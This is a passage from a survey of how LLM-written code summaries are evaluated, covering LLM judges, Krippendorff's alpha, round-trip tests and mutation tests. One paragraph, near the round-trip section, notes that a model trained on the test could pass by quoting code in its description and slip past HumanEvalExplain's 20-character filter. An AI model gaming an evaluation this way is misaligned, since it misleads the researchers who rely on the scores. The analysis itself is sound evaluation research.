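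Robinson and Kummerfeld prompt the model to act as a professional software engineer and judge the statement "Independent of other factors, I feel the new summary is accurate." The model lists the steps it would take to check this, then answers on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The results depend heavily on wording. In early tests, answers to a version of this question had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings of adequacy, which fell to 0.16 when "accurate" was changed to "inaccurate". Robinson and Kummerfeld also found it hard to score qualities separately. When they asked only about conciseness, the model's responses criticised incorrect information, and its scores still followed adequacy more closely than conciseness.

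Some judges also receive code from outside the function. They could then accept a summary because it sounds right for the project, so *Context Matters* (2026) prompts the judge to treat the function body as the primary evidence and to penalise claims that the code does not support.

### Judging with and without a reference

Robinson and Kummerfeld tested Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, two commercial models from the first half of 2024, and OLMo-2, an open model with 13 billion parameters. They ran Claude and OLMo-2 with and without the reference summary in the prompt. The table shows Spearman correlations with human ratings. The overall ratings come from Roy and colleagues, and the accuracy ratings come from Haque and colleagues. The adequacy ratings come from Gao and colleagues, who had ten professional developers rate Java and Python summaries.

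| Score | Overall quality | Accuracy | Adequacy (Java) | Adequacy (Python) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIDE | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| voyage-code-3 (embedding) | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o, with reference | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| OLMo-2, with reference | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| OLMo-2, no reference | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3 Opus, with reference | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
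| Claude 3 Opus, no reference | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Removing the reference did not significantly change the correlation between Claude's scores and overall quality (p = 0.68). Without the reference, the correlation was higher for accuracy and lower for adequacy. A reference may supply facts that the function alone does not contain, but a poor one can mislead the judge. In the data from Haque and colleagues, every other kind of score did much worse where the references were poor, but the LLM judges did not.

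Claude's lead over the voyage-code-3 embedding on overall quality was not significant either (p = 0.10), and the researchers had tuned their prompt on Claude, so the comparison between the three judges is not quite fair. In a small dataset that included summaries by GPT-4 and Gemini, people rated how well each summary explained why a method exists in its project. SIDE did better than all the LLM judges on this dataset, with a correlation of 0.45.

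Other studies disagree about whether LLM judges beat overlap metrics. He, Shi and colleagues compare two of them. In the study by Wang and colleagues, ROUGE, METEOR and a character-based metric tracked human ratings of code summaries significantly better than LLM judges did, while Wu and colleagues found the reverse. The two studies used different datasets, prompts and models, and such studies often use only a few hundred examples. Farjana and colleagues list a study that found correlations between 0.59 and 0.84 for an LLM judge, which is among the more optimistic results.

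### Krippendorff's alpha

A correlation shows whether two raters put summaries in the same order, but not whether they give them the same marks. Many studies of LLM judges therefore report Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same summary. D_e is the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled at random across summaries. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. The ordinal version, which suits ratings from 1 to 5, counts large differences more heavily than small ones.

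Suppose a person rates four summaries 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The Spearman correlation is 1 because the order is identical, but the ordinal alpha is 0.73 because the judge rates each summary one point higher than the person does.

Alpha can be low despite frequent agreement when nearly all the ratings are the same. If a person and a judge each rate the same ten summaries, giving nine a 5 and one a 4, but choose different summaries for the 4, they agree exactly on eight of the ten. Yet alpha is −0.06, because shuffled ratings would agree about as often. This matters for conciseness, where people give most modern summaries close to full marks.

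### GPT-4-turbo against nine human raters

Crupi and colleagues wanted to test judges on summaries by large language models, but the summaries in Roy and colleagues' data came from older systems. The people who rated those summaries had also agreed poorly, with an alpha of about 0.2 for content adequacy. Crupi and colleagues therefore built a new dataset from the longest functions in CoderEval, a benchmark of code from real projects, using 99 in Java and 99 in Python. Each function had its original developer's comment and summaries by five models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and three sizes of CodeLlama. Removing empty outputs left 1,163 summaries. Nine people with master's degrees in computing rated the summaries, three people to each. The same five models then rated all the summaries, including their own.

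For Java, the table gives each model's alpha with the median of the three human ratings. The top row gives the alpha among the human raters.

| Judge | Content adequacy | Conciseness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters, with one another | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.18 | −0.23 | 0.41 |
| CodeLlama 34B | −0.11 | −0.40 | −0.02 |
| CodeLlama 13B | −0.02 | −0.68 | 0.16 |
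| CodeLlama 7B | −0.04 | −0.64 | 0.04 |

GPT-4-turbo was clearly the best judge. Its alphas for Python were 0.63, 0.36 and 0.44. By the usual labels, its agreement on content adequacy was substantial in Python and moderate in Java. The two smaller CodeLlama models gave almost every summary a 4 for content adequacy, and the DeepSeek Coder models failed to produce a usable rating for more than half of the summaries. Adding the raters' detailed scoring guidelines to the prompt, or asking for step-by-step reasoning, did not help GPT-4-turbo overall.

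GPT-4-turbo was also too lenient, particularly with the worst summaries. Human raters gave CodeLlama 7B's Java summaries an average of 2.88 for content adequacy, while GPT-4-turbo gave them 3.51. GPT-4-turbo's own summaries, the best in the set, averaged 4.68 from the human raters and 4.81 from GPT-4-turbo. The gap between the best and worst models was therefore 1.80 points in the human ratings but only 1.30 in GPT-4-turbo's. A judge like this would understate a decline in quality on harder programs.

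### A fairer comparison with people

Whether an alpha of 0.58 is good enough depends on how well a person would do the same task. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) re-analysed these ratings and two other datasets, on commit messages and code readability.

Their main objection is to pooling the three human ratings into a single label, the median. If three people rate a summary 2, 4 and 5, the label is 4. A judge that answers 4 gets full credit although two of the three people disagree with it, and a judge that answers 2 is two points off although it matches one person's rating exactly. The median also smooths out individual quirks, so it is easier to match than another person's rating. The usual practice therefore favours the judge, because it compares the judge with the median but the humans with one another.

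The held-out-human baseline removes most of this mismatch. It compares each rater's ratings with the median of the other raters' and calculates a single alpha from all these comparisons. In ratings of how well commit messages explain the reason for a change, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.75 with the pooled label, against 0.69 among the six human raters, so it seemed to beat them, but the held-out humans scored 0.78.

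The correction is small for code summaries, because only two raters remain after one is held out, but the judge is clearly behind anyway. The next table shows results for three much newer models that the researchers also ran with the original prompt. The GPT-4-turbo figures differ slightly from the original ones.

| Criterion | Held-out human | GPT-4-turbo | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
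|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy, Java | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Content adequacy, Python | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Conciseness, Java | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Conciseness, Python | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Fluency, Java | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Fluency, Python | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Every model scores significantly below the human baseline in every row, and the newer models beat GPT-4-turbo in only 5 of 18 comparisons. Two systems that combine several ratings from GPT-5.4-mini did no better overall. One of them, CodeVisionary, matched people on conciseness but had an alpha of only 0.02 for fluency on Java.

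He, Shan and colleagues then grouped the summaries by how much the human raters agreed. Where all three gave the same mark for content adequacy, GPT-4-turbo's alpha was 0.63 for Java and 0.68 for Python, so it falls short even where people agree. Where all three gave different marks, it seemed to do better than people, with alphas of 0.45 and 0.41 against a human baseline of about zero. Raters disagreed this much on 4% of the Java summaries and 12% of the Python summaries.

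This apparent advantage is largely a result of how the contested group was chosen. Summaries were included because their raters disagreed, so agreement among those raters is necessarily low within the group. This does not affect a judge whose ratings were not used to choose the group. To test this explanation, the researchers used one human rater as the judge and chose the contested summaries by the other two raters' disagreement. The human judge beat the baseline by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, while GPT-4-turbo beat it by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries.

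They also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, that avoids pooling. For each summary, let J be the average distance between the judge's rating and the individual human ratings, H the average distance between the humans, and R the distance one would expect from a scorer that picks marks at random, in the proportions that the human raters used. Then

HCA = Σ w(R − J) / Σ w(R − H), with w = max(0, R − H)

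A random scorer gets 0, and a typical human rater gets 1. Suppose all five marks are equally common and three people all give a summary a 5. Random scoring then has an average error R of 2, the human disagreement H is 0, and a judge that answers 4 has an error J of 1, so it scores 0.5. If the three people answer 1, 3 and 5, they disagree more than random scoring would, so the weight w is zero and the summary doesn't count towards the score. On content adequacy, GPT-4-turbo scored 0.57 for Java and 0.66 for Python, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.59 for Java and 0.57 for Python. All three new models scored below zero on Java conciseness.

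Models two years newer don't agree with people any better, which is surprising given how much better they are at programming. The prompt may be one reason, since Crupi and colleagues selected it for GPT-4-turbo, and a model that took the definition of conciseness literally might give concise comments low marks. The newer models may also sometimes be right when the human raters are wrong. The raters were reading long functions from unfamiliar projects, and if a model notices a mistake that all three missed, its alpha goes down. The re-analysis measures agreement with people, so it doesn't show who was right.

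### Bias towards a model's own summaries

*Context Matters* defines self-preference bias as a judge's tendency to favour output from its own model family over equally good output from others. Such a bias would be a serious problem for research that uses GPT models both to write summaries and to rate them.

The evidence that judges favour their own code summaries is weak. Crupi and colleagues calculated how far each judge's marks were above or below the human median, separately for each source of summaries. GPT-4-turbo overrated the content adequacy of its own Java summaries by 0.13 points, less than it overrated GPT-3.5's summaries (0.39) or the developers' comments (0.29). CodeLlama 7B overrated its own summaries by 1.14 points, but only because it gave nearly everything a 4. When the task was to judge whether code was correct, GPT-4-turbo favoured its own code only negligibly. All the judges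 were much too harsh on code written by people.

Robinson and Kummerfeld found that Claude gave its own summaries the highest possible mark in 92.7% of cases. Nobody had rated those summaries by hand, so it is unclear whether Claude favoured its own work or the summaries deserved the marks. In the same study, GPT-4o ranked the GPT-4-based systems last, the opposite of self-preference. The researchers still recommend using an embedding score alongside the judge.

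Judges of other kinds of text have shown further biases, such as favouring longer answers or whichever answer comes first. Rating one summary at a time avoids order bias, and Robinson and Kummerfeld found that in most cases their judges' scores had almost no correlation with summary length. Since results vary so much between models, it is sensible to check each new judge against people, as *Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Fine-Tuning in Code-Related Tasks* (2026) did for GPT-5 Mini with a sample of 200 summaries.

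### Whether the judge has to understand the code

A judge has to work out which element a function returns to notice that "returns the largest element" is false, and a model has to do the same to write a correct summary. A program that is too complex for the model summarising it may therefore be too complex for the judge as well. In one simple case, GPT-4 wrongly described Khatib and colleagues' edited `get_min`, and a GPT-4 judge might well have accepted the description. If judges accepted wrong summaries more often for complex programs, their scores would hide part of any decline in quality, while rejecting correct but intricate details would exaggerate it.

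The best evidence for this worry comes from the other half of the study by Crupi and colleagues, where the models judged whether a function did what its description required. This is nearly the same problem as judging a summary, except that the model assesses the code instead of the text. The researchers used the functions' tests to establish which ones were correct. GPT-4-turbo accepted 50% of the faulty Java functions and rejected 54% of the correct Python ones. In a sample of mistakes by all the judges, 37% of the wrongly accepted functions contained a bug that the judge had missed. In 33% of the wrong rejections, the judge had made up a problem, for example by criticising statements that were not in the code.

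They also took 332 correct functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5 had both accepted, and rewrote each without changing its behaviour, for instance by renaming a variable or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. When they planted a bug instead, both models rejected at least 88% of the functions. Some of those rejections may have come from the same tendency to reject altered code, so the 88% figure may overstate how well the models detect bugs.

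Running the code seems to help the judge. He, Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Findeis and colleagues in which a judge labelled Python solutions as correct or incorrect. Its agreement with the true answers rose from below 42% to about 72% when it could execute code. This suggests that much of the difficulty lay in working out what the code does, and that judges with tools may be less vulnerable than judges that only read.

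However, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people most closely on content adequacy, the one criterion that requires careful reading of the code, and less on fluency, which hardly requires it. We would expect the opposite if understanding the code were the main obstacle. But the human raters also agreed with each other most on content adequacy, so it may simply be the clearest criterion. Checking a summary may also be easier than writing one, because the judge can use a specific claim to find the relevant lines.

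Neither Crupi and colleagues nor the re-analysis directly tested whether judges get worse as programs get more complex. Their functions were all among the longest in the benchmark, so they had no short ones for comparison. He, Shi and colleagues list the link between judges' biases and task complexity as a question for future research.

In tests of *Agent4cs* (2026), a system in which several agents summarise large codebases, automatic scores showed little of the difference in quality that human raters found between two versions. The human raters gave the summaries an average of 3.72 when the system ran on GPT-5 and 1.92 when it ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, gave the GPT-5 version between 3.92 and 4.00 and the Qwen version between 3.74 and 3.98. SIDE scored the two almost equally, at 0.778 and 0.772. Across all the versions, however, the judges' scores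 did rise with the human ones.

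## How well models explain single functions

Language models summarise code best when it is a short, self-contained function. In *Source Code Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models*, volunteers rated GPT-4's one-sentence summaries above the programmers' own comments in Java, Python and C. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4, but the 2024 experiment is still a useful record of how much the prompt, settings and programming language mattered at the time.

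### Prompts, settings and languages

The volunteers rated only summaries that the models wrote after seeing four examples. To compare prompts, the researchers ran the same four models on 600 functions, 200 in each language, and had GPT-4 rate the results from 1 to 5. They tried zero-shot, few-shot, chain-of-thought, critique and expert prompts. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model answers five questions about the code before writing its one-sentence summary. In critique prompting, it writes a comment, looks for problems with it and rewrites it. In expert prompting, it first writes a description of a suitable expert, which is then added to the prompt.

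The table gives the average rating over the three languages.

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought | Critique | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-Instruct (7B) | 3.27 | 3.81 | 3.24 | 2.10 | 2.73 |
| StarChat-β | 2.81 | 2.52 | 2.90 | 2.51 | 2.90 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.93 | 3.75 | 3.40 | 3.20 | 3.21 |
| GPT-4 | 4.49 | 4.24 | 4.54 | 4.40 | 4.42 |

The plain request was the best prompt for GPT-3.5 and scored within 0.05 of the best for GPT-4. Only CodeLlama-Instruct, the smallest model, gained much from a more elaborate prompt. Asking a model to criticise its own draft lowered the ratings of all four, perhaps because the first draft was usually adequate for a short function and the request to find problems pushed the model to change it anyway. GPT-4 also rated its own summaries, so the small differences between its scores for different prompts mean little.

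The settings that control randomness mattered even less. Across nine combinations of two such settings, GPT-4's average rating varied by at most 0.2 in each of the three languages.

The researchers also tested the models on ten programming languages. GPT-4's ratings ranged from 4.38 for Java to 4.05 for Prolog, a language in which a program consists of facts and rules instead of a sequence of steps. All four models did worst on Prolog, and CodeLlama-Instruct's rating fell from 4.03 for JavaScript to 3.23 for Prolog. The researchers suggest that the models had seen too little Prolog in training. When they collected functions with comments from the 50 most popular repositories in each language, they found 7,025 in Erlang but only 1,547 in Prolog.

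Finally, they sorted Java comments by purpose and tested 180 of each kind. GPT-4 averaged 4.40 for comments on what a function does, but 4.06 for comments on its properties, such as conditions that hold before or after it runs. The lower score makes sense because a property often depends on a small detail, like the choice between `>` and `>=` in `count_above`. GPT-4 averaged 4.28 for comments on why a function exists, but that figure is harder to trust because the code rarely contains the reason, and a judge can check only whether the stated reason is plausible.

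### Examples and context in the prompt

Farjana and colleagues take a more favourable view of examples in their review of 29 studies. Of these, 16 tested zero-shot prompts, 12 few-shot, 11 retrieval and 5 chain-of-thought, with some testing several. They conclude that examples help and that their relevance matters more than their number. Ahmed and Devanbu, for instance, found that a few examples from the same project let Codex outperform models trained specifically for summarisation. Gao and colleagues found that the most similar example generally worked best at the end of the prompt, next to the function itself.

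Much of the disagreement probably comes from the scoring, because most studies in the review use overlap metrics, which give higher scores to summaries that imitate the programmers' wording. Examples still help a team that wants its comments to follow a house style, but a GPT-4-class model didn't seem to need them to describe a short function well.

Adding more of a project's code to the prompt has had mixed results. Makharev and colleagues added 12, 25 or 50 retrieved chunks of a repository, which made no significant difference alone but helped when combined with examples. Shin and colleagues found that rewording the prompt eventually stops helping if the model does not have access to the function's project.

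The review includes 22 studies of functions, but only one of files and modules, two of repositories and four of code changes. The newest models it covers, such as GPT-4o, date from 2024. Many later models reason step by step without being told to, so the advice on chain-of-thought prompts may already be obsolete.

### The round-trip test

A rating shows whether a description looks right to a judge. The round-trip test instead checks whether the description contains enough information to recover the function:

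1. A model receives a function without its comments and writes a description.
2. The same model, or another one, receives the description without the function's code and writes a new function from it.
3. Software runs the new function on the original's unit tests, which are small programs that check its output for given inputs. The description succeeds if the new function passes them all.

Suppose a model describes `count_above` as "Counts the prices that are at or above the limit." A function rebuilt from that description will use `>=` instead of `>`, so it will fail a test in which one price equals the limit. The mistake would barely lower the score on an overlap metric, and a judge might miss it. The test also needs no reference summary.

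Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *OctoPack*, turned this idea into a benchmark called HumanEvalExplain. It extends HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems with tests, to JavaScript, Java, Go, C++ and Rust. A model explains each function, then has to rebuild it from that explanation. The explanation may be no longer than the problem's original description, and the software deletes any passage of 20 or more characters that matches the solution.

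The next table shows the percentage of functions that passed all tests on a single attempt. For comparison, it includes the same models' results when they wrote the functions from the original human descriptions.

| Model | Own explanation, Python | Own explanation, six languages | Human description, Python | Human description, six languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64.6 | 52.1 | 86.6 | 78.3 |
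| WizardCoder | 32.5 | 27.5 | 57.3 | 40.1 |
| OctoCoder | 35.1 | 24.5 | 46.2 | 35.5 |
| StarChat-β | 25.4 | 20.1 | 33.5 | 26.3 |
| StarCoder | 0.0 | 0.0 | 33.6 | 27.6 |

In 2023, GPT-4 solved 22 percentage points fewer Python problems from its own explanations than from the human descriptions. Missing or wrong information in the explanations accounts for only part of that gap. The models could not judge how many characters they were writing, so some explanations were too brief and others were cut off at the limit. The human descriptions also contain sample inputs and outputs, which make the problems easier. StarCoder scored zero because it answered with code instead of an explanation.

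*McEval* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 40 languages, with about 50 new problems in each. The GPT models of the time scored well above the open models. Scores were generally poor for JSON and Markdown, which are formats for data and text. The researchers attribute this to the complexity of the structures. A simpler possible explanation is that a JSON file has no behaviour to summarise, so a description that allows somebody to rebuild it has to repeat nearly all of its contents.

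### Newer round-trip results

The most recent scores come from Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *SONAR*. They had 11 models describe 500 Python functions, which included all of HumanEval and samples from three other collections, two of them with more complex tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and fast Google model, then rebuilt every function from each model's description, along with the function's name, its parameters and their types, and any imports.

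Dristi and Dwyer run the original and rebuilt functions on many software-generated inputs, instead of using unit tests, and report the share of inputs for which the outputs are identical. Gemini 2.5 Flash's descriptions averaged 0.88, and those of Kimi K2.5, a large Chinese model, averaged 0.87. Phi-3.5 Mini, with only 3.8 billion parameters, reached 0.82.

These scores are not comparable with GPT-4's 64.6% from 2023, though they look much better. A version of `count_above` with `>=` would be wrong only when a price equals the limit, so it could easily score above 0.9 on this measure while failing a unit test. The descriptions also had no length limit, and the rebuilder knew the function's name. Better models probably account for some of the improvement, but the published figures cannot show how much.

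To check the measure, Dristi and Dwyer took pairs of summaries of the same function and each independently chose the more correct one. They agreed on 84 pairs. The round-trip score was higher for the summary they chose in 96% of these pairs. When models rated the summaries directly, Claude Opus 4.8 favoured the chosen summary in 60% of the pairs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 51%. These two figures may understate the models' accuracy, because giving both summaries the same mark appears to have counted as wrong. Even so, running code is clearly a better way to find the more accurate of two similar summaries than asking a model to read them.

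The round-trip scores also predicted how useful a summary was to another model. For a subset of the functions, three models wrote a Java version or a faster Python version using only the summary. The round-trip score's correlation with success was 0.41 for the Java versions and 0.59 for the faster Python versions, compared with −0.09 and 0.07 for BLEU. This evidence is not fully independent, because both tasks are also a kind of round trip and one of the three models was the Gemini model that had rebuilt the functions.

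As in the 2024 comparison, more elaborate prompts made little difference to correctness scores. Telling the models to be correct, abstract, concise and fluent, or giving them two examples, did make the summaries less tied to implementation details.

### How a round trip can mislead

A capable model can rebuild a function correctly even from a vague description. Given the name `count_above`, the parameters `prices` and `limit`, and the useless summary "Processes the prices using the limit", most recent models would write the right function. This may be why a model as small as Phi-3.5 Mini came so close to Gemini, although the functions may also have been easy to describe.

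Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, measured how much the description contributes. They ran the second half of the test again with the description replaced by "TODO: Implement." and subtracted the result. They call the difference the lift:

lift = (score with the model's description) − (score with the empty description)

The same model wrote the description and rebuilt the code. On HumanEval, with descriptions of at most 128 characters, the results were as follows.

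| Model | With description | With empty description | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 40.2% | 9.8% | 30.4 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 34.8% | 15.2% | 19.6 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 31.7% | 11.0% | 20.7 |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 18.9% | 15.2% | 3.7 |
| PaLM 2-S | 8.3% | 8.5% | −0.2 |

Gemini Nano 2 did not need a description for most of the functions it rebuilt successfully, and PaLM 2-S did slightly better without one. Gemini 1.0 Pro scored higher than StarCoder2, but StarCoder2's descriptions added slightly more to its score. Dristi and Dwyer's correctness score does not subtract what a model can rebuild without a description, so some of the 0.88 would remain if the descriptions were empty.

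A good description can also fail the round-trip test if the model that wrote it must rebuild the function and is a poor programmer. Across the seven models that Allamanis and colleagues tested on HumanEval, the round-trip score had a correlation of 0.96 with the ordinary score for writing code from human descriptions. They rightly present this as evidence that the round trip is a valid measure of coding ability. But it also means that the score depends heavily on how well a model writes code, not only on how well it describes it.

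Dristi and Dwyer avoid this problem by using one strong rebuilder for every model, but a strong rebuilder is more likely to make up for vague descriptions. When they replaced Gemini as the rebuilder with two open models, the scores of individual summaries changed by 0.04 to 0.06 on average. These changes should partly cancel out over many summaries, but they are as large as the gap between Gemini's and Phi-3.5 Mini's average scores, so I would not read much into that gap.

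A model can also pass by giving the code itself as its description, since the rebuilder then only has to repeat it. Allamanis and colleagues consider this unlikely for models with ordinary training, but warn that it could arise naturally if developers trained a model to do well on the test. HumanEvalExplain's 20-character rule offers only partial protection. Every line in the body of `count_above` is shorter than 20 characters, so a model could quote them one at a time in a sentence and the software would delete nothing.

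Dristi and Dwyer did find milder copying. Gemini's summaries often went through the implementation step by step and reused words from the code. This made the functions easier to rebuild but the summaries less natural to read. Gemini could shorten the summaries by 58% on average without changing what the rebuilt function did. A round trip therefore favours text that is closer to a full explanation than to the brief summary a programmer would want above a function.

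### Comparisons with comments written by people

In *The Behavior of Large Language Models When Prompted to Generate Code Explanations*, Oli, Banjade and colleagues studied model-written explanations of code examples from introductory programming courses. The explanations consistently scored high for correctness but lower for completeness, conciseness and specificity. They were easy to read, at about the level of American students aged 12 to 14. Their content varied considerably with the wording of the prompt and the version of the model.

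*On the Quality of AI-Generated Source Code Comments* (Guelman, Leal and colleagues, 2026) compares model-written comments with the originals in three large Java projects: Spring Boot, Spring Framework and Google's Guava library. The researchers used only files created after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the comments. They also replaced the 6% of original comments they judged inaccurate. Two of the researchers, with six and seven years of software engineering experience, then rated GPT-3.5 Turbo's comments for 273 methods and 142 classes.

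| Rating | Methods | Classes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the original, or better | 52.0% | 71.8% | 58.8% |
| Needs minor changes | 25.3% | 14.1% | 21.4% |
| Needs major changes | 20.9% | 9.9% | 17.1% |
| Entirely incorrect | 1.8% | 4.2% | 2.7% |

The top row includes the 27.7% of all comments that the raters considered better than the original. These are good results for a model that was already old, but the raters knew which comment was the original and agreed with each other only moderately.

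Most of the comments in the middle rows were true but incomplete. For example, one method sets how long a server waits before it shuts down. The original comment explains that a task arriving during this period restarts the wait, and that the default is two seconds. The model wrote only that the method sets the duration of the period, which adds almost nothing to the method's name. The prompt contained only the body of the method, which may not have included the missing facts.

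The model's comments were better for classes than for methods, and their ratings rose slightly with the length and complexity of the code, with correlations of up to 0.30. We would expect the opposite if complexity made summaries worse. One likely reason is that longer code gives the model more information when it cannot see the rest of the project. Another is that a class may contain comments on its individual methods. One of the highest-rated comments mentions differences between two editions of the Guava library, which the model probably took from a comment inside the class. The share of entirely incorrect comments was higher for classes, but there were only six for classes and five for methods.

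### Test code

A unit test is usually a short function, but its purpose can be hard to summarise because much of the relevant behaviour is in the method it calls. The test checks that method's result with assertions, which are statements that must be true for the test to pass. *Assertion-Aware Test Code Summarization with Large Language Models* evaluates how well four models summarise 91 Java tests, using seven prompts. The prompts differ in whether they include the method under test, the messages programmers attach to assertions, and a plain-English version of each assertion written by GPT-4o.

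In one example, a test checks the name stored for a user. Given only the test, Codex wrote that the test verifies that an ID matches the expected one. When the prompt also included the method under test, Codex added that `getName()` returns this ID and that the constructor sets it correctly.

On average, however, an LLM judge rated the summaries slightly higher with GPT-4o's versions of the assertions (4.45 out of 5) than with the full method (4.35). The difference is too small to matter much in practice, although the assertions also take up less space in the prompt. It is also unclear whether the gain came from the assertions themselves, because GPT-4o had already done part of the interpretation.

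The high ratings may not hold for typical tests. The researchers kept only 91 of the 210 tests they extracted, selecting those with descriptive assertion messages and a usable comment by the programmer. Such tests are probably clearer than most. There is also little evidence from human readers. An earlier study by Djajadi and colleagues had only 11 participants and four tests.

### Invented details

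Some incorrect summaries mention things that do not exist, such as a parameter the function does not have or an exception it never raises. A round trip can miss these errors because the rebuilder may ignore the invented detail or add something the tests never check.

A direct way to find invented code elements is to extract every element that a summary names and search for it in the project. Farjana and colleagues report an "existence ratio" of about 95.74% for DocAgent, a system by Yang and colleagues in which several agents read the code, look up related code, write the documentation and verify it. If this ratio is the share of named elements that exist, as the term implies, DocAgent still invented about 4% of them, even with an agent checking the text. Farjana and colleagues' review also describes studies in which models invented less when the prompt contained retrieved code or a call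 graph, a record of which functions call which others.

Checking that the things named in an explanation exist in the code cannot catch false statements about them. "Returns the largest element in the heap" would pass as a description of `get_min`, because the function does return an element and the heap exists. In a more realistic example from Guelman and colleagues, a method of an immutable map only raises an exception. GPT-3.5 Turbo generated a comment that included the exception but also the false claim that the method replaces all the values in the map, which is what a method of this kind would do in an ordinary map.

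### What a high score on short functions establishes

A high score is good evidence that a model can describe ordinary, self-contained code accurately enough for another program to reproduce most of its behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the model worked out the behaviour from the code, because HumanEval's problems and solutions have been public since 2021 and a model that recognises a problem can describe it from memory. Muennighoff and colleagues warn that GPT-4 may have seen them in training.

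The functions in the round-trip tests also do what they were intended to do, so a model that relies on names and familiar patterns can get full marks. Functions with planted bugs are a harder test, and GPT-5.2 did far better on them than GPT-4.

The choice of functions also limits the results. Round-trip tests have to run the code, but Dristi and Dwyer note that almost all widely used summarisation datasets contain functions that cannot run by themselves. They therefore relied mainly on programming benchmarks, where a function rarely depends on an object's state, another thread or code in a different file.

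## How accuracy falls from single functions to classes and threads

In an experiment published in February 2026, Khatib and colleagues tested GPT-4's summaries of programs without running any code, which let them include classes and threads. Accuracy fell from 76.5% on single functions to 17.3% on programs with several classes and parallel threads. This is the most direct evidence so far that summaries get worse as programs get more complex. But the researchers also counted a summary as wrong if it was too general, so part of the fall may be due to missing detail rather than false statements.

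### How the mutation test works

The method comes from software testing, where programmers plant small faults, called mutations, in a correct program to see whether its tests catch them. Khatib and colleagues used mutations to see whether a summary changes when the code does:

1. The model explains the original program in plain English.
2. A researcher makes one small edit that changes what the program does.
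3. The model explains the edited program in a fresh session, so it has no record of the original.
4. A person compares the two explanations. If the person can identify the edit from them, the model succeeds. Otherwise it fails.

The edits were of three types. Statement mutations remove, repeat or move a line. For example, deleting `count += 1` from `count_above` makes the function return 0 for every list. Value mutations change a constant, such as the counter's starting value. Decision mutations change an operator, such as `>` to `>=`.

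One of the programs was a merge sort, which splits a list in two, sorts each part and merges the results. It first checks whether the list has more than one item, since a shorter list is already in order. When the researchers changed this check from `> 1` to `> 2`, GPT-4 wrote that the function checks whether the length is greater than 2, which counted as a success. When they changed the splitting point from half the length to a third, GPT-4 wrote that the code contained a mistake.

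GPT-4's summaries could pass without explaining the consequences of an edit. For example, they did not have to say that the `> 2` version can leave a list unsorted because it never sorts a pair. They also did not have to say that splitting a pair at a third of its length gives an empty list and the same pair again, so a standard merge sort with this edit would call itself until it crashed. Khatib and colleagues note that in many cases the models mentioned the edit but still presented the result as the intended behaviour.

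They decided against a round-trip test, in which a model rebuilds the code from its summary, because that model's own mistakes could hide whether the summary had captured such a small change.

### GPT-4's results on twelve programs

The researchers prompted GPT-4 to write the 12 Python programs, then edited them by hand. Three programs consisted of a single function, three of one class, three of several classes, and three of several classes with multiple threads. Each program had 27 mutants, three for every combination of mutation type and location (the first, middle or last third of the code), for a total of 324. Two of the researchers independently judged every pair of summaries and agreed on 96.6% of them.

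| Program | Mutations identified | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single function | 62 of 81 | 76.5% |
| Single class | 27 of 81 | 33.3% |
| Several classes | 23 of 81 | 28.4% |
| Several classes with threads | 14 of 81 | 17.3% |
| All | 126 of 324 | 38.9% |

GPT-4's accuracy fell by 43 points from single functions to single classes, then fell again with multiple classes and again with threads, by another 16 points in total. The association between category and accuracy is significant overall (p < 0.001), but the same kind of test on the three class categories alone gives a p-value of about 0.06. So there is good evidence that GPT-4 did worse on programs with classes than on single functions, but much weaker evidence that it kept getting worse as programs gained more structure.

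A class may be harder to explain than a single function because its methods depend on one another. For example, `get_min` returns the smallest item in the heap only because the method that adds items keeps the smallest one at the front. If somebody breaks that method, `get_min` gives wrong answers, although its own code hasn't changed. With threads, the order of events is also uncertain. If two threads each add one to a shared counter that stands at 5, both may read the 5 before either writes its result, leaving the counter at 6 instead of 7.

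The location of the mutation made no significant difference (p = 0.89). Khatib and colleagues tested location because people remember the beginning and end of a list best, and language models sometimes miss information in the middle of a very long input. Their programs were probably too short for location to matter, as most had no more than a few hundred lines.

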